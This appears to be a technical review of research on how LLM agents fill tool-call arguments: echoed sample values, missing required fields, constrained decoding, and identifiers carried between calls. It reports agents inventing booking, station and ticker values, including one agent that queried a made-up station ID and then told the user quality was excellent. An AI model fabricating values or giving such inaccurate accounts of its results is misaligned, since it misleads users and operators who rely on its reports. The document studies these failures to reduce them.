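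Anthropic also advises developers to use realistic values in samples, such as real city names and plausible prices, instead of "string" or "value". This makes sense for teaching a format, since BOOKING_ID_HERE doesn't show the model what prefix or digits an ID has. But a copied realistic value may belong to somebody's booking, whereas a copied placeholder is easy to recognise and usually fails. A developer could avoid most of that risk by choosing a sample in the right format that the server will never issue, and having the server reject it with a clear error message. If the model still copied the sample, the call would fail without cancelling anyone's booking.

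### What happens when the schema changes

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how much schema design matters when the task stays the same. They rewrote the schemas of a simulated set of 168 tools in 31 ways, for example by combining tools, renaming them, removing descriptions or splitting one action into several calls. Software translated each call back into the original action, so every version allowed the same results. Nine open models attempted 2,748 requests with the original and all 31 rewrites, and two closed models attempted them with 13 of these 32 versions.

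Success rates ranged from zero to 97% depending on the model and the schema. Combining all the tools of one domain into a single tool lowered the open models' success rate by a median of 19 percentage points. Several older models failed almost completely when one action needed a series of dependent calls. Removing descriptions, reordering arguments or nesting them inside another object changed success rates by at most 4 points. The newest open models in the study were the most robust, but the success rates of the two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, varied by 32 points between schemas.

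In some of the failures, the models seem to have copied a name into the wrong place. In the combined version, a tool called `execute` has an argument, `operation`, whose permitted values are the old tool names, such as `set_thermostat`. Several models kept calling `set_thermostat` as a tool. When the researchers carried out such calls instead of rejecting them, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate rose by 69 points. The model had identified the right action but sent it in a form that the schema did not allow. It may have copied the name from the schema, or it may have learned in training to call tools with similar names.

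The effect of earlier calls was clearer. For tests on four existing benchmarks, Liu and colleagues had to rewrite the conversation history to contain only the new tool names, because the model copied any old names left there on its next turn and the call failed. The models tested were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-27B, so copying from earlier calls also occurs in models larger than Gumaan's. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

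None of the changes isolated the effect of sample values. On BFCL, one of the existing benchmarks, removing descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 23 points, but this removed any sample values in the descriptions as well as the explanations. In the simulated tests, the researchers made sure that the user's request contained the needed values in nearly every case. The models therefore rarely had to supply a missing value, which is when a sample is most likely to end up in a call.

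### A test for the echo rate

A direct test would need requests that leave a value out. The quantity to measure could be called the echo rate:

echo rate = P(argument = sample | sample shown, no real source) − P(argument = sample | sample absent, no real source)

Suppose a weather tool's description gives "San Francisco, CA" as its sample location, and a user asks about the weather without saying where they are. The numbers here are invented. In 100 runs with the sample, the agent asks for the weather in San Francisco 30 times. In 100 runs without it, the agent does so 4 times, because San Francisco appears often in the text that models learn from. The echo rate is 30% − 4%, or 26 percentage points. With so few runs, the uncertainty is about 10 points either way if the runs are independent.

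The subtraction addresses the weakness in the vowel-counting study, where a match could be luck. It matters a lot for San Francisco and for an ID like USR-12345, which a model might well make up by itself. A placeholder such as "N/A" also needs the subtraction, since models have other reasons to write it. For BK-10234 and BOOKING_ID_HERE, the second probability should be close to zero.

A brief search found no study that has run this test. An ordinary example can easily miss the problem. In Anthropic's documentation on sample inputs, San Francisco appears in both the tool's description and a sample call, and the user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model would send the same call whether it copied the sample or read the question.

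Replacing the sample with another in the same format would make a fairer comparison than deleting it, because deletion would also remove the information about format. Half the runs could show BK-10234 and the other half BK-58162, and the researcher would count how often the model produces each number in each half. For models that reveal their log-probabilities, the researcher could also use the two contexts to calculate a version of Gumaan's presence effect, although Llama-3.2-1B's results show why the number of actual copies should come first.

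The researcher should also record what the agent does in the remaining runs. In another hypothetical case, an agent without a sample makes up a booking number in 50 runs out of 100. With the sample, it copies BK-10234 in 30 runs and makes up a number in 20. The echo rate is 30 points, yet the agent sends a false value in 50 runs either way. Removing the sample would replace the copied numbers with invented ones, which are harder to find in a log.

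## Missing information and fields that must be filled

Suppose a user of the travel company's agent writes, "book me on the 9:40 to Lisbon on Friday". The booking tool requires a `cabin` argument, which the user hasn't given. An agent missing a value can ask for it, look it up with another tool, leave the field blank or make something up. Here the schema doesn't allow a blank, and if the user has no saved preference to look up, the agent can only ask or guess.

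A guess can be hard to undo. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. One agent assumed Apple, called a tool to get the ticker symbol and added AAPL. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added it but left Apple on the list. Another agent, trained to handle uncertainty, asked for the company's name first.

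A tool returned AAPL, so that value had a source. The agent had no source for "Apple", which it used in the previous call, so a check of only the last call would find nothing wrong. Apple is also a common example in documentation (Anthropic uses it for a stock-price tool), and we can't tell from this case whether the agent copied the name or made it up.

### Constrained decoding

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. With constrained decoding, software works out which tokens could continue a text that fits the schema, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, the new probability is

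*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*s*), summed over all *s* in *A*

for an allowed token, and zero for any other. The table applies this to `cabin`. The probabilities are invented, and each value counts as one token for simplicity.

| Next token | Model's own probability | Only the three cabins allowed | "unspecified" also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| economy | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| business | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
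| first | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| unspecified | 0.80 | 0 | 0.89 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The model gave the three cabins a total probability of only 10%, but the strict list forces it to choose one, and it chooses economy 60% of the time. The finished call looks the same as one from a model that gave its chosen cabin a high probability. Adding "unspecified" to the list fixes this example only because the model already gave that answer a high probability. If that probability had been 0.001, adding the option would have changed almost nothing.

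A model that doesn't know the booking ID can still write "unknown" in a text field such as `booking_id`. Checking after the call that the value is "BK-" followed by five digits would catch this placeholder. But if the decoder enforces that pattern as the model writes, the model can't write a placeholder and has to invent the digits.

These limits apply only once the model has started a call. By default, it can instead write an ordinary message asking the user for the missing information. According to Anthropic documentation from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, developers can prevent this by requiring the model to use a tool. Anthropic then begins the reply in a way that forces a call, and the model can't write any text before it, even if the developer asks it to. With that setting and a required `cabin` field, the agent can't ask the user before it books.

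### Thirteen models and an unanswerable form

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much the answer format matters when the honest answer is "I don't know". The main test used 40 made-up social media posts. Each showed counts of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, and the model had to describe how people were reacting. Any concrete description was therefore a fabrication. Usman used three formats:

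- free text of two to four sentences;
- a JSON form in which every field accepted either "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value;
- a JSON form with required fields, including a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

A program scored the forms, and a judging model scored the free text. Each figure is the percentage of 40 trials (53 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the two forms) in which the model fabricated something.

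| Model | Free text | Form with a way to decline | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
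| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Haiku's result on the required form was zero because it refused in all 40 trials, writing an explanation instead of JSON. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. These refusals are honest, but a program waiting for JSON would crash.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes fabrication. The evidence is very clear for GPT-5.5, which fabricated in 2% of trials with free text and 100% with the form, on the same posts. It is weak for most of the others, because nine of the thirteen models already fabricated in at least 82% of the free-text trials, so the form could not raise their rates much. However, a model that must choose a sentiment from a list with no "unknown" can only make one up or break the format, so the 100% mainly shows that GPT-5.5 never broke the format.

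A second test supports that reading. Usman gave the four commercial models 20 customer-support tickets without a transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials. Among the required fields, it made up the customer's sentiment in all 20 tickets, complaints in 3 and a quote in none. The quote was a text field, so the model could write that no quote was available. The Claude models fabricated nothing in any format, and Sonnet refused the required form every time, although it had filled in the same kind of form for 90% of the posts. Opus returned valid JSON with its own structure, including a status of "insufficient_data", which a program could still read. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly.

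Giving each field a way to decline worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but the nine open models still fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman then ran five of them using constrained decoding, with a grammar that allowed them to decline. In about 200 trials, they never declined to give the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they declined 12 times on a fourth field, how controversial the post was. Usman takes this as a sign that the models avoid declining where it would leave them without an answer. A simpler explanation is that they gave declining a very low probability to begin with, which would fit their free-text results.

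With the required form, telling six models not to infer sentiment made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by leaving every field empty. There were only 10 trials per model.

### How far the result carries over to tool calls

*PhantomFill* gave the models a form to fill in and no tools. The closest equivalent is a forced tool call with a required argument, such as `cabin`, whose value must come from a fixed list. An agent making that call has the same two choices GPT-5.5 had, except that constrained decoding would prevent it from breaking the format. I expect the result to carry over almost unchanged.

 

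With the default setting, an agent can search for the missing value or ask a question instead of making the call, and GPT-5.5's free-text answers suggest that it would often ask. Most identifiers are also text fields, where GPT-5.5 tended to write a disclaimer. If it did the same in `booking_id`, the result would be a placeholder, which the tool would usually reject. The 100% is therefore a reasonable warning about required lists, but a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.5 invents booking numbers.

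### Deleting a value from the request

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, from July 2025, comes closer to the question because its models did call tools. Its five types of failure are:

- missing information, where the model omits an argument that the task needs;
- redundant information, where it adds one that the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results;
- a hallucinated name, where the tool has no such argument;
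- task deviation, where a value conflicts with the task, such as the wrong region, date or ID;
- specification mismatch, where a value has the wrong type, range or format.

The researchers collected 600 runs for each of four models and altered the input in 15 ways. Six alterations changed the tool's documentation, four changed the user's request and five changed what the tools returned. They compared the resulting 9,000 altered runs per model with the original correct ones. The table gives the percentage of runs with task deviation after some of the alterations.

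| Model | First / last value deleted from the request | Wrong types in the documentation | Examples removed | Descriptions reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.2 / 58.8 | 46.0 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2 / 55.2 | 37.8 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.3 / 50.5 | 49.0 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 41.7 / 44.3 | 14.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |

Deleting one value from the request led to off-task values in about 42% to 59% of runs. The models usually sent some value anyway, leaving out a needed argument in only 3% to 10% of runs. In some of the other runs the deletion did no harm, because the rest of the request still implied the value (for example, "Japanese language" implies the deleted code "ja") or because the model found it with another tool.

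Removing the examples had a much smaller effect. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, it was about the same as the effect of reordering the descriptions, which suggests that most of those deviations are ordinary variation between runs. Qwen2.5-Plus got worse without examples. If these models had often copied sample values by mistake, removing the samples should have helped. But the requests in that test still contained the real values, and the study never removed a value and its example together.

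The scoring may even hide some copying. The researchers noticed that examples in the documentation could prevent failures when the request lacked information. If an example happened to match the deleted value, a model that copied it would have passed even though the request did not contain that value.

One of the study's cases looks like placeholder copying. A user wanted worldwide search trends for "Bitcoin". After the tool rejected "world" as a region, the model tried "COUNTRY", then "US", then gave up. The study classifies this as specification mismatch.

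All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The test also had a single turn and no user to answer questions, so it shows what these models did when asking could not have helped them.

### Whether current agents ask

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 200 multi-turn conversations from BFCL in which the user's request lacks a required value and the user supplies it on the next turn. The table shows how often each model asked a question at any point and how often it passed BFCL's own test, which checks the final state.

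| Model | Asked (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5 | 74.5 |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.5 | 22.0 |

xLAM-2-70b, a model specialized for tool calls, hardly ever asked and had the best pass rate. In one failure of this kind, an agent filled the gap with the placeholder "my_token". In another, where a tool was missing, it sent "card123". Both runs still passed, because the agent repeated the step correctly once it had the missing piece. A developer who chose a model by its pass rate would get one that guesses.

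GPT-5.4 asked for missing information less than half as often as the older GPT-5, so newer models don't always ask more. But the gap disappeared on another benchmark, τ²-bench, where Zhao and colleagues found 36 tasks in which the agent had to ask for information, and both models asked in all of them.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent agents that operate a web browser. A language model played 44 users and rewrote 74 tasks in each user's words, often leaving out requirements. The agent could ask the user up to five questions. In tasks that involved an action, such as booking or sending, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 53.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in only 6.4% and Grok 4.6 in 2.8%. In tasks that only required finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8% and every other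 model in less than 5%.

Of the 609 questions that nine models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were still useful, because some users had asked to review things before the agent acted. The omitted requirements also cover more than tool arguments, so these figures don't directly show how often argument values were missing.

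An agent can also guess and state its assumption. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when information was missing, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap without saying so. A traveler who reads "assuming you have a car" can correct a plan before booking a hotel. If a tool call changes records, for example by booking a flight, the agent has to state the assumption before the call so that the user can correct it in time.

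### Whether reasoning training increases fabrication

Companies train many agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If the reward counts only completed tasks, an agent that guesses a missing value correctly can receive more reward than one that asks the user for it, so this training could plausibly teach a model to guess.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model invents a tool or misuses an irrelevant one when the tool it needs is missing. They took 296 tools, obtained requests that only the matching tool could answer, and gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one. A judging model counted the failures. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks in two ways, using the same data and reward but including a written reasoning step in only one.

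| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination with no tool (%) | With an irrelevant tool (%) | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the hallucination rate. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. The comparison is good, but the version that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better, so its extra hallucination could come from the reasoning or from learning more from a reward that never favored declining.

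The test of models with a switchable reasoning mode is less convincing. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 4.1% of cases with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four answers out of 296. With an irrelevant tool available, turning reasoning on raised its rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, but raised the larger Qwen3-32B's rate only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specified change, with everything else matched, improved reasoning and made the model less factually reliable. They found none, but their standard is strict, and they say that failing to meet it doesn't show the harm is absent. Their result tempers the finding of Yin and colleagues but doesn't directly rebut it, partly because Yin and colleagues measured calls to tools that did not exist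 rather than factual reliability.

The details of training seem to matter a lot. In one comparison that Yu and colleagues discuss, all four models trained on demonstrations before reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions, while the three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of the sets. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. However, GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and it asked for the missing value in nearly every BFCL conversation. Reasoning training evidently can increase fabrication in small models, but it doesn't necessarily produce an agent that guesses.

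None of this evidence tests missing arguments directly. Models specialized for tool calls rarely asked questions, which is consistent with the idea that training for task completion encourages guessing, but Zhao and colleagues could not tell which stage of training was responsible.

Training can also reduce hallucination. Yin and colleagues trained their worst model on pairs of honest and fabricated answers, which cut hallucination when no tool was available from 90.2% to 55.8% but lowered the model's score on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. *StateAlign* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on cases with missing information. A language model creates these cases by removing one value from a user's message, such as "in Lyon" from "tomorrow's weather in Lyon for my cycling trip". The rewritten message must not contain a marker such as "[city]", presumably because that would reveal that something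 is missing.

### The cost of asking

A question takes the user's time, and Song and colleagues note that people who want a quick answer may find it an unnecessary delay. Whether it is worth asking depends on what a false value would cost. If *g* is the probability that a guess is false, *a* the probability that the value is still false after asking, *L* the loss from a false value and *c* the cost of the question, the agent should ask when

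(*g* − *a*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent's guess at a missing value is wrong 10% of the time, the user's answer is wrong 1% of the time, and a question takes the user one minute. If booking the wrong cabin takes two hours to sort out, asking saves an average of 0.09 × 120, or about 11 minutes, and is clearly worth it. If a weather forecast for the wrong city wastes one minute, asking saves only about five seconds, less than the question takes. This comparison is difficult for the agent to make because it has to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong, which requires some reliable sign of its own uncertainty.

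Simply making an agent ask more questions doesn't seem to help. Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it must ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, its average score fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be chance, and it took 9.5 more steps per task. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. In the runs that got worse, the simulated user had answered with a new constraint, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed it. Real users may invent fewer details, so the experiment probably understates the value of asking, but it does show that *a* can be larger than expected.

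The timing of an intervention also matters. Zhao and colleagues had software withdraw a suspicious call and tell the model not to use a tool on that turn. Success fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, largely because the software often intervened on turns where the model should have called a tool. Success rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13 percentage points, when the software intervened only on the turn where something was actually missing and sent a fixed reply declining to act. That version relied on the benchmark to identify the turn, which a working product can't do.

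Another approach is to have ordinary software prompt the user for the value. In *System 1 agents* (2026), when a required argument is missing or uncertain, the program shows the user the argument's name and the first 120 characters of its description, and uses whatever the user enters. For `booking_id`, the user would see "The booking to cancel, e.g. BK-10234". The sample is helpful here because a person knows it is only a sample. However, the program prompts the user only if it detects a gap, and it may not detect one if the model has already filled the field with an invented ID such as BK-88213.

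## Identifiers that must come from an earlier call

Sometimes the user can't supply a missing value but another tool can, as when `list_bookings` returns the booking number that `cancel_booking` needs. Dependent arguments like this one can go wrong in three ways:

- The agent skips the lookup and makes up a number such as BK-88213.
- It sends both calls in the same reply, so it has to fill in `booking_id` before the lookup returns anything.
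- It waits for the result but copies it wrongly, for example as BK-77801 instead of BK-77810.

### A made-up station number

The factory case mentioned earlier comes from *The Semantic Training Gap*, a May 2026 paper from Siemens. An agent built on Qwen3-32B had twelve tools for analyzing production data from a simulated plant. A user asked about defect trends at "the bonding station", and the agent queried the database for station BOND-1. The station's real identifier was S4, because it was the fourth of six on the line. The query found no rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In fact, it had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. (The paper also describes a chart of failure modes in the agent's answer, which is hard to square with an empty result.)

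The paper then measured how often this happens. The agent was asked one question per tool in each of six simulated plants, including ones for aircraft parts, drugs and drinks, for a total of 72 questions. The questions used ordinary names such as "bonding station". The agent answered every question twice, once with tools that accepted any text as an identifier and once with tools that accepted only values from a fixed list of the plant's real identifiers, with information about each one attached.

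With free text, the model invented the identifier in 31 of the 72 calls (43%). The invented identifiers were plausible, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 for the station that presses tablets. With the list, it invented none, and all 72 calls returned correct results.

Only 14 of the free-text calls returned correct results, so the 43% understates how badly that round went. The paper is unclear about the rest. Its table counts 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, but its text says the empty results came from invented identifiers, which would leave 27 calls unexplained.

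The 0% is less surprising, because software that accepts only listed values will block an invented one whatever the model does. But a bare list wouldn't show which station does the bonding. A model given only S1 to S6 could pick S3, and the tool would return real data about the wrong station. The information attached to the list presumably prevented this, but the experiment did not test the list without it.

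The experiment also doesn't cleanly test skipped lookups, because none of the twelve tools appears to look up station identifiers. The free-text agent therefore probably had to guess or ask. The experiment covered only one model, and the paper warns against generalizing the 43%.

A fixed list works for stations because they seldom change. To do the same for bookings, a travel company would have to fetch each user's current bookings and put them into the schema before the agent starts, which amounts to doing the lookup in code.

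### Chains of functions with hidden links

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, tested dependent arguments more directly. Their program, FuncBenchGen, generates tasks in which the agent can find every value it needs if it calls the right functions in the right order. It builds each task as follows:

1. It draws a graph of the required functions, with an arrow from each function to any other that needs its output. The researchers set the number of functions and the length of the longest chain.
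2. It adds functions that the task does not need. Some of these are "connected", meaning that they accept an output from a required function.
3. It gives each function a random name, such as func_yep, and each variable a random three-digit value.

The agent sees the functions but not the graph. The user's message gives it one or more starting values, such as mfmjsy = 731, and names the variable it has to find. The agent works out the order of the calls from labels in the function descriptions. If func_yep produces a "type_beo with subtype_dej" and func_ayj needs an input with the same label, func_yep has to come first. A function that receives a wrong number returns a random number instead of an error, so the agent gets no warning that it made a mistake.

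The random names ensure that a model has not seen the task in training, but they also remove clues that agents normally have. For example, an agent can easily guess that `list_bookings` returns booking numbers. These tasks are therefore probably harder than ordinary ones that need the same number of calls.

GPT-5 did best of the seven models. It solved 72.5% of the tasks that needed five functions, but only 15.0% of those that needed twenty. Long chains accounted for much of the difficulty. Among tasks that needed ten functions, it solved nearly 90% when the other functions all fed directly into the last one, but fewer than 30% when the longest chain had four to eight links. Extra functions lowered accuracy more when they were connected than when they were unconnected.

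The program classifies errors by checking, in order, whether the function exists, whether the call has the right number of inputs, whether each input already has a known value, and whether that value is correct. The first two checks found almost no errors.

| Model | Value not yet known (% of errors) | Incorrect value (% of errors) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 20.4 | 6,054 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.8 | 33.2 | 13,180 |
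| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.1 | 28.3 | 5,756 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.3 | 17.9 | 235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.0 | 25.8 | 9,472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.2 | 26.8 | 3,597 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.8 | 33.2 | 8,560 |

Values that the model did not yet know caused over 66% of each model's errors. These percentages are shares of wrong calls, not of failed tasks, and an agent that continues after one mistake can make many more. Gemini-2.5-Flash made few errors because it usually gave up after about one call in the tasks it failed.

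A value in the first column may have been copied from an unrelated result rather than invented. The functions accept only whole numbers, so an agent without the right value has to send some other number. In one run, GPT-5 never called two of the required functions and gave the last function the outputs of two other functions, so a search of the record would have found both numbers. The category also combines skipped lookups with lookups sent too late, because the agents could send several calls at once.

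Maekawa and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which each function returned its own output plus a list of every value the agent had obtained so far. The list contained nothing new, yet GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3% (from 50 to 65 of 80 tasks). GPT-5 therefore seems to have had trouble keeping track of values it already had, as well as working out which functions to call. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

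A developer could add such a list to real tools with a small wrapper, but the list would also repeat any wrong values the agent had obtained through earlier mistakes.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The models tested on FuncBenchGen date from 2025, and its functions have no purpose beyond the test. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more realistic work, such as issuing refunds and changing software settings. In 570 of the 656 cases in its benchmark, SafeActBench (October 2026), the model has to use tools. In the other 86 it only judges a proposed action. Five models were each run in two harnesses (the programs that run the agent loop), which makes ten pairs. One harness was associated with the model's own family, and the other, Inspect, was the same for all five.

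The benchmark keeps an "Evidence Ledger" for each run. It records what the agent has established, which call established it, and which charge, person or other record it concerns. Suppose an agent tries to refund charge C2 but has looked up only charge C1, and both are for $49.99. C1's amount does not count as evidence about C2, although it would if the benchmark only searched for matching text. Similarly, if a later call needs a refund's ID, the agent must use the ID returned by the call that made that refund.

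Lin and colleagues report two measures for the 131 cases that need exactly one action. The early-action rate is the share of runs with an attempted action in which the agent first tried to act before finishing the required lookups. The second measure is the share of runs that fully succeeded among those in which the agent finished the lookups before its first attempt. Each pair of figures in the table lists the result for the model's own harness first, then the result for Inspect.

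| Model | Acted too early (%) | Succeeded once evidence was complete (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8 / 43.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8 / 50.4 | 97.2 / 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9 / 39.1 | 100.0 / 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3 / 37.0 | 97.5 / 98.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 / 46.3 | 97.7 / 93.2 |

Agents that finished their lookups nearly always got the action right, including its arguments. Forcing every agent to finish might not bring success close to 100%, though, because the runs in which agents finished without being forced may have been the easier ones.

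Acting early less often does not necessarily improve results. GLM-5.2 acted early far less often in Inspect than in its own harness, but it failed to act at all in 37% of cases, compared with 1% in its own harness. Its success rate was nearly the same in both (31.3% in Inspect and 32.1% in its own harness).

The table shows that current agents often leave lookups undone, but the early-action rate does not measure how often they then make up an identifier. The single-action cases need 6.5 lookups on average, and some of these lookups check a condition, such as whether a charge can be refunded. An agent can skip such a check and still send the right charge number.

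The models were much better at judging evidence than at gathering it. In 100 single-action cases, three of the pairs approved a correct proposed action 95% to 99% of the time when they were given all the evidence. When the same pairs had to do the work themselves, they succeeded 28% to 52% of the time.

An agent may also call the right tool and still act without the record it needs. In another test, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases. Three pairs still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the missing record, though possibly to request a different one.

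In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol sent a wrong identifier after it had gathered all the evidence. The task was to submit a filtered bibliography for a review. A lookup returned cites_filtered_v3 as the citation set and rev_cutoff_61 as the review. The agent's submission call had the right review but gave the citation set as cset_filtered_61. This looks like a blend of the two identifiers, but the published record of the run omits three of the five lookups, and one of those could have contained cset_filtered_61. The benchmark blocked the call, so the agent submitted nothing.

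In another run, the same model correctly carried a revision number from one action to the next but put a change number, CHG-DIAG-013, in a field that needed the service's name, admin-api. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed a five-step hospital task without such errors, though each of the last four actions needed an identifier from the previous action.

### Calls sent together with their lookup

Many models can write several tool calls in one reply, which saves time if the calls are independent, such as requests for the weather forecast in two cities. But the model writes the whole reply before any tool runs. If `list_bookings` and `cancel_booking` are in the same reply, the model has to guess the booking number it passes to `cancel_booking`.

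*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that send calls one at a time with agents that send them in parallel without planning which calls depend on others. Each agent had two attempts at each ToolBench task.

| Model | One call at a time (% solved) | In parallel, no dependency plan (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 55.5 |

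The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to write down the dependencies first and to send together only the calls whose inputs were ready. The trained model solved 59.9% of the tasks. The training also taught it to search for suitable tools, so better ordering accounts for only part of the gain.

When Yue and colleagues removed the part of the training reward that scored this planning, single-attempt success fell from 49.7% to 44.6% and the model took slightly fewer turns. They suggest the model may have been sending dependent calls before their inputs were ready. This would fit both changes, but they did not count such calls.

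An agent can safely write a dependent call in advance if the software lets it refer to a pending result. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses a notation called $ref for this. The agent could write both booking calls in one reply and set `booking_id` to `$1.bookings[0].id`, meaning the ID of the first booking that call 1 returns. The software runs call 1 and puts the ID from the result into the second call.

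Such a reference resembles the placeholder BOOKING_ID_HERE, since neither is a booking number. But the reference specifies where the real value will come from, and the software inserts that value before the tool runs, whereas an accidental placeholder goes to the tool unchanged. A reference would also go to the tool unchanged if the software didn't support the notation. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore tell the model in the system prompt when it may use references, and their software rejects them with an error in other cases.

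Small models seem to need training to use the notation. Before training, Qwen3-4B never used it. Afterward, it solved 99.4% of tasks like those it had trained on, with 41% fewer tool-call turns than when it made one call at a time. On NESTful, a separate test of chained calls, the trained models rarely used references. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to training data that covered references to identifiers and addresses but not to calculated values.

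A reference prevents the agent from inventing or miscopying the ID, but the agent still has to choose the right record without seeing the list. If the user has both a flight and a train to Edinburgh on Friday, `bookings[0]` may be the train. The researchers' rules reduce this risk by requiring the agent to ask the user to confirm an irreversible action before taking it. Even so, when two contacts had the same name, their trained model never asked which one the user meant, and it invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks.

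### Copying the returned value

Without references, the agent must copy the identifier character by character. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured copying on a much larger scale in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They gave 11 open models lists of numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and asked for Python code containing every number exactly. They tested two versions of the request, running each model about 100 times for each version and list length.

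With 100 numbers, 44% of runs were perfect for one version of the request and 39% for the other. None of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers was perfect. Many of these longer runs failed completely, and 45% of the runs with 300 numbers contained none of the numbers on the list. Those failures are weak evidence about copying a single booking number.

On the shorter lists, which are more useful here, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers in every run, for a total of about 20,000 numbers of 28 digits each without an error. Llama 3.3 70B missed about one number in 300, and a third of its runs had at least one miss. Six of the other models reproduced fewer than half of the numbers on average.

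A capable model should therefore rarely miscopy a single identifier from a recent result. However, an agent has to pick the identifier from a context that may contain many similar ones, which the copying test did not require.

### Values from the request and values from earlier results

Dependent arguments are only one source of wrong values, so FuncBenchGen's figure of over 66% may not apply to every chain of calls. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) uses ComplexFuncBench, a set of 1,000 travel tasks that need 3.26 steps on average. It cites an earlier finding that wrong argument values made up 78.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors on this benchmark. That total includes values the model should have taken from the user's request, such as dates and places, as well as identifiers from earlier results.

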